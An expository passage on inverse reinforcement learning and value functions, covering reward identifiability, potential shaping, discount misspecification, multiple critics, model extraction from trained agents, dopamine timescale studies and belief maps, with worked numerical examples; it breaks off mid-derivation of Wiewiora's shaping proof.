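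Without a critic, an observer of this walker could set v to zero everywhere. The reward would then be λ log π(a|s), which for λ = 1 is −0.29 for crossing, −1.39 for waiting and 0 for the coffee. The walker's habits are optimal under this reward, and every state has a value of zero. A critic with a value of 10 in the café rules this reward out. According to the 2021 paper, many popular methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make a similar choice. They set action probabilities in proportion to the exponential of the immediate reward, which amounts to assuming a constant value function and treats the agent as short-sighted.

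In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that fitting rewards of the form λ log π with a standard method is equivalent to copying the observed behaviour by maximum likelihood. They also extend the identifiability results from finite tables to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, they show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. But they measure this error using the curvature of the training loss, so it doesn't count changes in the weights that leave the loss unchanged. More trajectories don't help distinguish between sets of weights that lead to the same behaviour.

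### Anchors in econometrics

Economists who study repeated choices have faced the problem of the missing n numbers for decades. They usually solve it by assuming that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known in every state. Kang credits the identification theorem to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and gives Rust's 1987 model of bus-engine replacement as an example. The anchor in that model is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is an input, so it does not have to be estimated from the data.

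The anchor works by producing the value function. Let a₀ be the anchor action, r₀ its known reward, and λ = 1. The choice rule makes log π(a₀|s) equal to Q(s,a₀) − V(s), and Q(s,a₀) is r₀ plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Combining the two gives

V(s) = r₀(s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s)

V is the only unknown, and it has only one solution because γ is below 1. The formula from the 2021 theorem then gives the reward of every other action.

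Suppose the observer of the first walker has no critic but knows his policy and the discount, and assumes rewards of 0 for waiting and 10 for the coffee. Waiting leads back to the kerb, so the value there satisfies V = 0.8V + log 4, which gives V = 6.93. The reward for crossing is then 6.93 − 8 − 0.29 = −1.36.

Suppose waiting actually carries a reward of −0.5, perhaps because of the rain. The correct value at the kerb is then 4.43, and the correct reward for crossing is −3.86. The anchor was wrong by 0.5, which made the reward for crossing wrong by 2.5. The error is five times larger because waiting leads back to waiting, and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The observer would see no sign of this error. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, a documentation page for estimation software, warns that a wrong anchor still gives a reward consistent with the observed policy, but can lead to false predictions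 for a changed environment.

The known reward in the corridor is a much smaller assumption than the econometric anchor. Because the values were known, one reward in one room was enough to find the discount. The econometric anchor needs a known reward in every state and takes the discount as given, because the entire value function is missing.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to avoid anchors by learning the split between reward and potential. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's steps from an imitator's, using a score that is the sum of a reward term and a shaping term. Kang shows that if training reaches its ideal end point in a deterministic environment, the score equals log π(a|s), which can be computed directly from the expert's choices. Extracting the reward from the score requires four conditions: the reward depends only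 on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the transitions are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches the ideal end point exactly. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. As another substitute for an anchor, the 2021 paper proposes observing the same reward under two discounts or in sufficiently different environments.

### A discount that is slightly wrong

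*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under two standard models of noisy choice, rewards that produce the same policy can differ only by potential shaping and by how each action's reward is spread over its possible next states. All such rewards rank policies identically as long as the environment and the discount stay the same, so for some purposes it is harmless not to know which of them produced the behaviour.

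The guarantee disappears if the discount changes at all. For any two different discounts, however close, rewards that are indistinguishable under the first can have different optimal policies under the second, provided the choice of action affects where the agent goes in at least one state. The paper measures the disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and the set of rewards that fit has a diameter of 1, the largest possible. If an investigator assumes the wrong discount when inferring the reward, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under any discount. If the investigator assumes the wrong dynamics, however small the mistake, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to come within any distance below 0.5 of the true one, and two rewards 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated.

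A small error in the discount can change the best policy. Suppose the first walker's reward is shaped with a potential of −1,000 at the crossing and zero elsewhere. The rewards are then −800 for leaving home, 200 for waiting, 1,000 for crossing and still 10 for the coffee. With a discount of 0.8, waiting forever is worth 200/0.2 = 1,000 and crossing is worth 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, so crossing is better by 8, as it is under the original reward. With the same rewards and a discount of 0.81, waiting forever is worth 200/0.19, or about 1,053, and crossing about 1,008, so the best policy is never to get the coffee. For a discount even closer to 0.8, a larger negative potential has the same effect, and the walker's behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential can be.

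A critic limits which rewards are possible. Under the shaped reward, the first walker's value at the kerb would be 1,007.5, so a critic that assigns 7.5 there rules out that reward. This limit makes inferring rewards from values far less sensitive to an error in the discount. If an investigator uses γ′ instead of γ, the implied reward changes by only (γ − γ′)PV. In the café example, using a discount of 0.81 changes the implied reward by −0.075 at home and by about −0.09 at the crossing.

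A shift of that size matters more when the values are large compared with the rewards. The agent that receives 1 at every step has values of 100 under the true discount of 0.99. Calculating its reward with a discount of 0.98 instead gives 100 − 98 = 2, twice the real reward.

### Discounting that is not exponential

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point to evidence that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fits human choices better.

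In their example, with k = 1, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the results for 30. It can also go home, for a reward of 0, instead of buying or instead of exercising. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

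Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways an agent might deal with such reversals. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership. Even the value of the starting state is therefore ambiguous until the kind of agent is specified.

Suppose a critic stores the value of the full plan, evaluated afresh from each state. These values are 1 before buying the membership, −1 before exercising and 30 before the enjoyment. With γ = 0.5, the one-step subtraction gives the correct reward of −16 for exercising, but it gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for buying, when the true reward is −1. No other discount gives the correct reward for buying, because the formula gives 1 + γ, which is never negative. The later rewards are worth 2 at the start and −1 one step later, and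 multiplying −1 by a positive discount cannot give 2.

The rewards are still uniquely determined if the investigator knows the weights and the route. Working backwards, the investigator finds that the last reward is 30, the one before it is −1 − 30/2 = −16, and the first is 1 + 16/2 − 30/3 = −1. The difficulty arises only for critics trained on complete outcomes with hyperbolic weights. The ordinary TD update uses a single γ, so a critic trained with it to convergence satisfies the Bellman equation with that γ, however the person who designed its rewards discounts the future.

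Behaviour alone leaves the reward even more ambiguous. Skalse and Abate prove that the choices of noisy naïve and sophisticated agents determine the reward only up to an adapted form of potential shaping, which has no simple formula and must be computed backwards from the end of the episode. In nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, rewards that are indistinguishable under one discount function lead to different behaviour under another, unless both functions give the same relative weight to a reward one step away. They leave to later work the case where the investigator assumes the wrong discount function.

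## What several value functions reveal together

At a discount of 0.8, the critics of the two walkers to the café have the same three values. Suppose each walker also has a second critic, trained on the same walks and rewards but with a discount of 0.5. For the walker who waits a quarter of the time, the value at the crossing satisfies V = 0.5 × (1/4 × V + 3/4 × 10), which gives 4.29. For the walker who always crosses but dislikes traffic, it is −0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. Comparing the second critics therefore distinguishes the two walkers, which comparing the original critics could not do.

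Value functions at different discounts distinguish delay from dislike because the discount changes only the effect of the delay. Her dislike of traffic lowers the value by 0.5 at any discount, since she feels it at once. His waiting lowers the value by 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 when the discount is 0.8, but by 5 − 4.29 = 0.71 when it is 0.5.

Extra critics help only if they have something in common. If each new critic had its own unknown reward, it would add one value and one unknown reward per state, so any dynamics would still fit all the critics. The critics here share a reward and a policy, and differ only in a discount that the investigator knows.

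### How many critics are enough

Written out as a series, the value table at discount γ is

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

The column Pᵏr lists, for each starting state, the reward the agent expects k steps from now. Each critic is a sum of these same columns with different weights, so a set of critics carries information about the separate columns.

With n states, n critics can be enough to determine both P and r. This works if three conditions hold. First, episodes never end, so each row of P adds up to 1. Second, the critics have different known discounts γ₁ to γₙ, all between 0 and 1. Third, the columns r, Pr, P²r, …, Pⁿ⁻¹r are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

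The proof first shows that the value tables V₁ to Vₙ are independent. Suppose some weights cᵢ make the sum of all the cᵢVᵢ zero. Each Vᵢ is (I − γᵢP)⁻¹r, so multiplying the sum by all n factors (I − γⱼP) removes the inverses and leaves q(P)r = 0, where q(x) is the sum over i of cᵢ times the product of (1 − γⱼx) for every j other than i. This polynomial has degree at most n − 1, and r to Pⁿ⁻¹r are independent, so q must be zero everywhere. At x = 1/γᵢ, every term of q vanishes except the one with cᵢ, whose other factors are not zero, so each cᵢ must be zero.

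Now suppose another pair, P′ and r′, gives the same values. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives, for every critic,

(P′ − P)Vᵢ = (r − r′)/γᵢ

Since the n tables are independent, some weights uᵢ combine them into a column of ones. Both P and P′ leave this column unchanged because their rows add up to 1. Multiplying the equation above by uᵢ and summing over i therefore gives 0 on the left and (r − r′) times S on the right, where S is the sum of the uᵢ/γᵢ. If S is not zero, then r = r′. The equation then becomes (P′ − P)Vᵢ = 0 for n independent tables, so P = P′.

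We still have to rule out S = 0. If we divide each Bellman equation by γᵢ, multiply it by uᵢ and add the results, we find that the sum of uᵢVᵢ/γᵢ equals Sr plus the column of ones. If S were zero, this sum would equal the column of ones, which is also the sum of uᵢVᵢ, so the tables weighted by uᵢ(1/γᵢ − 1) would add up to zero. Since the tables are independent, every uᵢ would have to be zero, and the sum of uᵢVᵢ could not be a column of ones.

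The number of equations agrees with this. The unknowns are n² transition probabilities and n rewards. The n² known values give n² equations, and the requirement that each row of transition probabilities add up to 1 gives n more. If episodes can end, the rows no longer have to add up to 1, and one more critic supplies the n missing equations.

### Two states that alternate

If an agent alternates between states A and B and receives a reward of 1 in B, the values of A and B are 0.667 and 1.333 at a discount of 0.5, and 2.222 and 2.778 at a discount of 0.8.

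An investigator who has only the critic for a discount factor of 0.5 can't tell whether the agent sometimes stays in A. If it stays with probability s, the Bellman equation requires a reward of s/3 in A, so any s from 0 to 1 fits with a matching reward. The critic for a discount factor of 0.8 requires a reward of 4s/9 instead. These rewards are equal only if s is 0, so the agent always leaves A and the reward in A is 0.

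The same calculation works for B. If the agent stays there with probability t, the two value functions imply rewards of 1 − t/3 and 1 − 4t/9. These are equal only if t is 0, so the reward at B is 1.

### When more discounts do not help

The condition on r, Pr, P²r and so on fails in some ordinary environments. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) construct environments with four or more states in which the dynamics cannot be determined even by someone who knows the rewards and the action values for every policy at every discount factor.

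This example follows their construction. From a start state that gives no reward, an agent moves at random to one of three rooms and stays there forever. The rooms give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at each step. The probabilities of reaching them are either 1/3 each or 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In both cases the expected reward is 1 at every later step, so the start state has the value γ/(1 − γ) for every discount γ. The columns Pr, P²r and all later ones are identical, so together with r they span two dimensions out of four.

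Even when the condition holds, P and r are averages over the policy, so state values at extra discounts still do not reveal the rewards for single actions. The requirement that all critics evaluate the same policy can also fail in practice. If an engineer trains a separate agent at each discount, the agents may learn different policies, each with its own P.

### Why small errors matter so much

A small error in one value can make the inferred rewards and transition probabilities badly wrong. Suppose the critic with discount factor 0.8 in the alternating world gives A a value of 2.2 instead of 2.222, an error of 1%. Solving the two equations for A then gives a 17% chance of staying there and a reward of 0.06. If the value is 1% too high instead, the chance of staying comes out at −24%, which is impossible.

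The problem gets worse as the number of states grows. The discounts must lie between 0 and 1, so with more critics some discounts have to be close together. The value tables for those discounts are nearly the same, and the inversion has to magnify the small differences that contain the information.

The timing of distant rewards is hard to determine at every discount, so adding critics does not remove this difficulty. For example, the value of a reward of 1 after ten steps differs from that of two rewards of 1/2, after nine and eleven steps, by ½γ⁹(1 − γ)², which is at most about 0.0027 at any discount γ. For a reward of 1 after two steps and halves after one and three, the largest difference is 0.074, about 27 times as large. Critics accurate to 0.01 could therefore tell the nearby schedules apart, but not the distant ones, however many discounts they covered.

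In practice, a decoder therefore has to favor some solutions over others, for example by suppressing the combinations of values that are most sensitive to noise. This is called regularization. It makes the answer stable but requires an assumption about what reward schedules look like.

### Separating the size of a reward from its delay

For many purposes, an investigator does not need all of P. They may want to know only how much reward follows a given state, and when. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, study this smaller problem in simulated agents and in mice.

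With a single reward of size R after t steps, the value at discount γ is Rγᵗ. A value of 6.4 at a discount of 0.8 could come from a reward of 10 two steps away or a reward of 8 one step away. At a discount of 0.5, the first reward would give a value of 2.5 and the second a value of 4. Dividing the values at the two discounts cancels R and leaves (0.8/0.5)ᵗ. If the values are 6.4 and 2.5, the ratio is 2.56, or (0.8/0.5)², so the delay is two steps and the reward is 6.4/0.8² = 10.

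For several rewards, Masset and colleagues write the values at many discounts as a table of weights multiplied by the list of expected rewards at each future step. The row for discount γ is 1, γ, γ² and so on. This multiplication is the z-transform, the discrete form of the Laplace transform. It can be inverted, so applying a fixed, regularized inverse to the values gives the expected reward at each delay.

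In their simulated test, Masset and colleagues used a track of 15 states. The agent met one reward per episode, and the reward's size and position changed only between episodes. The agent learned the value of the starting cue by TD at discounts of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A separate network, trained across episodes by trial and error, then used only these values to produce an answer. A comparison network received three copies of the value at whichever discount did best, so it had as many inputs but only one timescale. They scored each network by its fraction of correct answers after 2,000 training episodes.

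In one task, the network had to report when the reward would come, whatever its size. It could do this when given values learned with several discounts. A single discount can give a small reward soon the same value as a large one later. With several discounts, the network could report the time even before TD learning had finished, provided all the estimates started from similar values and learned at the same rate.

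In another task, agents had to report the cue's value under hyperbolic discounting, and only those with several discounts could do so reliably. A mixture of exponential critics can do this because averaging γᵗ over all discounts from 0 to 1 gives exactly 1/(1 + t), which is a hyperbolic weight.

In the remaining task, the agent experienced the track once, with small random rewards in every state, and had to report the cue's value without that noise. If the main reward comes early, a short-sighted value is better because it ignores most of the later noise. If it comes late, the agent needs a far-sighted value to distinguish it from the noise. An agent with several discounts can estimate the delay and then choose which value to use.

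### Timescales in dopamine neurons

Masset and colleagues then asked whether brains have such a set of values. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain are widely thought to signal the TD error. The team trained eight mice on four odours, each predicting water after a different delay: 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded 78 identified dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met criteria such as a firing rate above two spikes per second after the cue.

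When an odour appears, no water has arrived yet and the value before it is approximately zero. The TD error is then the discounted value of what the odour predicts, so a neuron's response to the odour can be used as a measure of value. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour that signalled the shortest delay, while others' responses declined gradually as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted individual neurons' responses better than a hyperbolic one. The fitted discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

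To decode the delay, Masset and colleagues built the table of weights from half the trials and applied its regularized inverse to the neurons' responses in the other half. The decoded delays closely matched the true ones. For all four odours, they were more accurate than delays decoded after shuffling the neurons' identities. They were also more accurate than the predictions of a model with a single discount, except at the 0.6-second delay.

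Decoding worked about as well on simulated data with the same number of trials, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from the small sample. The decoding of the real data used neurons pooled from several mice, but the method also worked separately in the two mice that had enough neurons to analyse on their own.

A discount fitted to one task might reflect that task more than the neuron, so the team also recorded 90 neurons from 13 mice as they moved along a virtual track and received water 7.35 seconds after the start. Many neurons became more active as the reward approached, but others became less active or rose and then fell. Differences in the neurons' discounts explained this variety. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discounts from one task correlated with those from the other at 0.45, and the discounts from the track helped decode delays longer than 0.6 seconds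 in the odour task.

It is less certain that the brain contains several critics. The data from the track fitted both a model in which all the neurons share one value function and a model in which each neuron contributes to its own. Masset and colleagues treat these models as extremes of a range. Under the shared model, the neurons compute errors differently, but there is only one value function, so there are no others to compare it with.

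All four odours predicted water, so these recordings test whether delays can be recovered, but not reward sizes or kinds. No set of discounts can reveal the kind of reward, because every critic still trains on a single total at each step. Several discounts can separate a coffee worth 12 from its price of 2 only if the walker pays and drinks at different steps, so that the two rewards have different delays.

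The transform also recovers only the expected reward at each delay, so it gives the same result whether the agent receives a reward of 5 on each of two steps or a reward of 10 on just one of them, chosen by a coin toss.

### Two agents instead of two critics

An investigator without any critic can get a similar benefit from watching two agents with the same reward. The theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* about agents with a bonus for randomness gives one reward for each choice of value function. If two such agents differ in discount or dynamics, each has its own version of that formula, with value functions v and ṽ. Since the reward is the same, setting the versions equal gives

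λ log π(a|s) − λ log π̃(a|s) = ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] − v(s) + γE[v(s′)]

The investigator knows the left-hand side from the two policies. The unknowns are the 2n values on the right, and there is one equation for every pair of state and action. If these equations determine v up to a constant, the reward is also determined up to a constant. That constant remains unknown because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices. With a critic, the investigator could find it, since adding c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ).

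The theorem needs the two situations to be "value-distinguishing". This condition fails if some functions w and w̃, neither of them constant, satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action. Adding either side to the reward would then be potential shaping for both agents at once, and neither would change its behaviour. The condition obviously fails if both agents have the same discount and dynamics, because w̃ = w is then a solution.

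It also fails if actions do not affect where the agent goes. In the alternating world, A leads to B and B leads to A whatever the agent does. Adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting 0.5 in B is shaping for an agent with a discount of 0.5, with w = (1, 0), and also for an agent with a discount of 0.8, with w̃ = (1.67, 0.83). So watching the two agents does not reveal which state has the higher reward, although two critics with discounts of 0.5 and 0.8 would determine the rewards.

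The same paper includes a numerical test with 10 states, 5 actions, and random rewards and dynamics. The investigators gave a fitting procedure the dynamics and the exact policy of an agent with a discount of 0.95. From six random starting points, the procedure matched the policy almost perfectly but found the wrong rewards. Given the policy of a second agent as well, with a discount of 0.25, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. These are errors in fitting exact inputs. When policies are estimated from data, stability depends on how sensitive the equations are to small changes. The paper measures this sensitivity by the ratio of the equations' largest singular value to their second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because the rewards are determined only up to a constant.

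One agent with a deadline can also be enough. Its choices change as time runs out, so what it does with each amount of time left adds information about the same reward. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, the investigator knows the final reward, and the reward at earlier steps does not depend on time. If the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, its policy over d + 1 steps determines the reward up to a constant.

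### Recovering the environment when the rewards are known

Critics can also share their dynamics and differ in their rewards. If the investigator knows those rewards, the critics can reveal the environment.

The table of discounted visits for the walk to the café already shows how. Each of its columns is a value function for a reward of 1 in one state, so three critics with these rewards would supply the whole table. It equals (I − γP)⁻¹, and its inverse is

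| | Home | Crossing | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Crossing | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Café | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting this inverse from I leaves γP, with rows (0, 0.8, 0), (0, 0.2, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0). If the investigator knows that the walk never ends at home or at the crossing, the first two rows must each sum to γ, so the discount is 0.8. Dividing γP by 0.8 gives the walker's transition probabilities. A fourth critic has values 6, 7.5 and 10, and multiplying the inverse by these values gives that critic's unknown rewards, 0, 0 and 10.

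This simple inversion requires every critic to evaluate the same policy. Many agents instead learn a different policy for each goal, where a goal is a reward function. Letcher and colleagues show that action values can still reveal the dynamics in such cases. They attach the reward to the state the agent enters, so each action value is the average of the arrival value, r(s′) + γV(s′), over the possible next states. The investigator can compute the arrival value for each state and goal.

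In a deterministic environment, an action leads to one state, so the investigator only has to find the state whose arrival value equals the action's value. In a random environment, each goal gives one linear equation for the unknown transition probabilities, so an environment with n states generally needs n goals. The numbers of goals below are enough to determine the dynamics from exact action values, given the policies and rewards.

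| Environment | Goals that are enough |
|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | 1, for almost every reward function |
| Finite, random, n states | n, for almost every set of n reward functions |
| Finite, at most N possible next states per action | N − 1 if those states are known, otherwise 2N − 1, for almost every choice of rewards |
| Continuous, deterministic, d dimensions | 2d + 1 bell-shaped rewards, if the value function is smooth enough |
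| Continuous, random | A region of bell-shaped goals, or small targets covering the whole space, if one policy serves all goals |

"Almost every" excludes some of the most common rewards. In a deterministic maze with a single reward at the goal, the value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal. Two rooms at the same distance have the same arrival value, so you can't tell from the action values which of them a door leads to. Different dynamics can therefore produce the same values, which researchers call value equivalence. Adding a little random noise to the reward in each state makes the arrival values differ with probability 1, and one goal is then enough to identify where each door leads.

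The guarantee for a single goal assumes exact values. Letcher and colleagues prove that matching still works if the errors in the action values, summed over the goals, are below Δ/(2(1 + γm)), where Δ is the smallest gap between the arrival values of any two states and m is the number of actions. Meeting this bound can require very accurate critics. In a maze with four actions and a discount γ of 0.99, states one and two steps from a goal worth 1 differ by about 0.01 in arrival value, so the errors must be below about 0.001. The gaps are even smaller further from the goal.

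Even with a target for every state, a rare coincidence can make the dynamics impossible to recover. Letcher and colleagues give a three-state example in which the equations fail to determine the dynamics only when the discount γ is exactly 1/√2.

### Extracting a model from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues extract the dynamics with a method they call P-learning. Ordinary value learning adjusts values to fit the environment, but P-learning keeps the trained values fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the environment until the Bellman equation holds. For finite tables, they prove that P-learning converges and that, where the values don't determine the dynamics, the result keeps whatever was in the initial guess. An investigator can therefore get a model that looks complete even though some parts come from the agent and others from the initial guess.

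In tests on FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms, the method recovered the deterministic version almost perfectly from one goal. Four goals were enough for a version with wind, and 20 were enough for a version with random teleporting.

Letcher and colleagues also trained agents to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents learned four goals, each a target position for the fingertip, and received a reward only when the fingertip was within 0.2 of the target. The theorem for continuous spaces requires far more goals. The learned action values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect, yet the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted models, for a more distant fingertip position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular velocity. All three were close to optimal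 in the original simulation, although no training goal had rewarded velocity.

Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This correlation does not show that more accurate models caused the higher returns.

In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, one agent trained on four positions and another on four velocities. The model extracted from the position agent had an error of 0.0067. The models from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. This agreement fits the idea that agents with different goals learn the same environment. It also means the two models share most of their errors, which could come from the agents' common training setup or from the extraction method. Agreement between two extracted models is therefore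 weak evidence that either is correct.

The theorems do not explain why four goals were enough in these continuous environments. The model has to fit the values at many states at once, and a neural network tends to learn smooth dynamics, which may supply some of the information that the goals do not. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments, and their results do not cover agents that see only part of the state.

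An extracted model could also help recover the rewards behind a critic whose reward is unknown, since it provides the dynamics needed to compute r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]. Getting V from Q also requires the policy, which often follows from the action values, for instance when the agent always takes the best action. But if the critic were as inaccurate as the ones trained on Reacher, its errors would carry over into the computed rewards, even with a nearly perfect model of the arm.

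## What records kept during training add

An agent walks through the corridor from A to B to C and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. Its critic starts with a value of zero for every room and learns by TD with a step size of 1/2 and a discount of 0.9, updating each room's value as the agent leaves it.

| After episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

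After three episodes, the table shows only that B has a value of 0.45. A log of every step also shows that 0.225 of this came from the reward in the first episode, 0.225 from the reward in the second, and nothing from the third.

### Splitting a value among past rewards

The TD update, with its terms rearranged, is

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + αR + αγV(s′)

Each update sets a state's new value to a weighted sum of its old value, the reward and the next state's value. If the old value and the next state's value are already divided into shares from earlier rewards, applying the same weights to those shares gives each earlier reward's share of the new value. The latest reward, R, adds a share of αR, where α is the learning rate.

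In the corridor, the first reward raises C's value to 0.5. In the second episode, B's value becomes 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225, all of it due to the first reward. C's update then halves its old value and adds half of the new reward, so its new value of 0.75 consists of 0.25 from the first reward and 0.5 from the second. In the third episode, B's update halves its old value of 0.225 and adds 0.45 times C's value. The first reward therefore contributes 0.1125 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.225 to B's new value, and the second contributes 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. The third reward arrives after B's update, so it contributes nothing to this value.

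For a whole run of N updates, let e_k be a column with a 1 for the state that update k changes and zeros elsewhere. Let G_k be the matrix that carries out update k with the reward left out. Then

V_N = G_N ⋯ G_1 V_0 + Σ_k G_N ⋯ G_{k+1} α R_k e_k

The first term is the contribution of the starting values V_0, and each term of the sum is the contribution of one reward. The split is exact at every moment of training and can be computed without knowing the dynamics or the policy. The log must contain the starting values, the step sizes, the rewards, and the states in the order they were updated. If the critic instead updated the rooms from C back to A at the end of each episode, the same three walks would give B a value of 0.619, with 0.169 from the first reward and 0.225 from each of the others.

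A learned value can look accurate even when much of it comes from its starting value. If every room's value starts at 1 instead of 0, B's value after three episodes is 0.9125, close to the correct 0.9. The rewards still account for only 0.45 of it, and the other 0.4625 is left over from the starting values. That leftover share shrinks with further visits, but a state the agent never enters keeps its full starting value.

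### Where the exact split stops working

Many critics store weights instead of a table. In linear function approximation, each state has a fixed list of features φ(s), and its value is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights w. The TD update is

w ← w + α[R + γφ(s′)·w − φ(s)·w]φ(s)

This update is also linear in the reward and the current weights, so the log can be used to divide the weights, and therefore the value of every state, exactly among the rewards. The shares can look very different from those in a table. Suppose a critic has one weight, with features of 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. The first reward raises the weight from 0 to 0.5, which gives B a value of 0.45 after one episode. In the table, B took three episodes and two rewards to reach 0.45.

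Q-learning trains action values toward a target that uses the highest action value in the next state. Taking a maximum is not linear, but once we know which action had the highest value at each step of a training run, the updates are again weighted sums. For that run, we can then split the learned values into contributions from each reward.

A reward's share of a value can be larger than the amount the value would lose without that reward. Suppose the next state has two actions with values of 1 and 0.9, and the 1 comes entirely from one past reward. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 0.9, and all of it is credited to that reward. Without the reward, the other action would have had the highest value, and the target would have been 0.81, only 0.09 lower.

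For a neural network, even the values learned in the actual run cannot be split into a separate contribution from each reward. An update changes each weight in proportion to the TD error multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that weight, and the slope depends on the other weights, which earlier rewards have changed. For example, a critic might compute its value for C as the product of two weights that both start at 0.5. With a step size of 1/2, one update gives C a value of 0.19 if the reward is 0, 0.47 if it is 1, and 0.88 if it is 2. The first unit of reward adds 0.28 and the second adds 0.41, so there is no fixed amount of value per unit of reward. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the size of recent gradients, make the learned values depend nonlinearly on the rewards even for a linear critic.

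Copies of the network saved at each update show exactly how much each update changed B's value, and these changes sum to the final value minus the starting value. But they don't show which rewards produced the changes, because a value often changes in an update that involves no reward. In the corridor, B's value changed twice, and the agent received no reward either time.

### Belief maps

Instead of storing every step, an engineer can keep the running count of future visits that Yau and colleagues call a belief map, H. Whenever Q-learning updates Q(s,a), it also makes the change

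H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a)]

Here 1(s,a) is a table with a 1 for the state-action pair being visited and zeros elsewhere, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning update with 1(s,a) in place of the reward.

Their consistency theorem applies when the tables H and Q both start at zero and the reward is a fixed function of state and action. Multiplying each entry of H(s,a) by the reward for that entry and summing the products then gives exactly Q(s,a) at every stage of learning. The proof is by induction. Both sides start at zero, and they stay equal because every update applies the same weights to both.

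In the corridor, B's belief map after three episodes contains 0.45 visits to C, half the true number. The map does not show which episodes produced the value. If the rewards at C had been 2 in the first episode and 0 in the second, B would have the same value and the same map, and only the log would show the difference.

The zero start matters because the map leaves out whatever the starting values contributed. If the rooms start at 1 and the map at zero, the map accounts for 0.45 of B's 0.9125, and the other 0.4625 comes from the starting values. A map that starts at zero therefore also shows how much of a value is left over from the initial guess. According to Yau and colleagues, a map with random starting entries breaks the equality at first but eventually converges to the true visit counts.

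For deep networks, a second network learns to predict the map, but the guarantee no longer holds. The proof by induction requires both a zero start and linear updates, and randomly initialized deep networks have neither.

One of the three standard tasks used to test the method was a simplified blackjack with only two moves, "hit" and "stick", which the agent learned from 500,000 hands. The dealer's cards make the reward random, so this version has four added end states (bust, won, drew and lost) to give each state a fixed reward. For a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for "hit" peaks at a total of 20, as expected when so many cards count as ten. A second agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past hands, tends to stick too early. Its map shows that this is because it overestimates how often a hit leads to going bust. A simulation of the actual game would not reveal this error, because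 the extra visits to the bust state exist only in the critic's estimate.

The second task was cartpole, in which a cart must balance a pole. The agent saw positions and speeds only in coarse bins, with 162 possible combinations. Its belief maps spread over many more states than the path it took. Yau and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the bins, because the same exact starting position always leads to the same path, but an agent that sees only the bin cannot tell which path it is on.

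In the taxi task, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Maps from early in the trip overlay several possible routes, which narrow to one shortest path as the trip goes on. One map showed that the second-best action would leave the car stuck in the same place. A deep network produced similar but only approximate maps.

The number of entries in a full set of maps grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions, so it needs 9 million entries to cover 3,000 action values. Yau and colleagues say the method suits small problems best, and they suggest counting visits to human-level concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of visits to individual states. Research on successor states, including work by Blier and colleagues, addresses the related problem of learning visit counts in large or continuous spaces. Those counts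 describe where a policy leads but do not reproduce the errors of a particular half-trained critic, as a belief map is meant to.

### Shaping rewards and starting values

If a log records the starting values, we can subtract them, but they can also take the place of shaping rewards. Wiewiora's proof compares two Q-learners that have the same experiences. The first receives the shaping rewards, and the second instead starts with action values that are higher by the potential Φ.

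Suppose that up to some step both tables have changed by the same amounts, so that the second learner's table is still higher by Φ. Let Q be the first learner's current table. Its error is

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)

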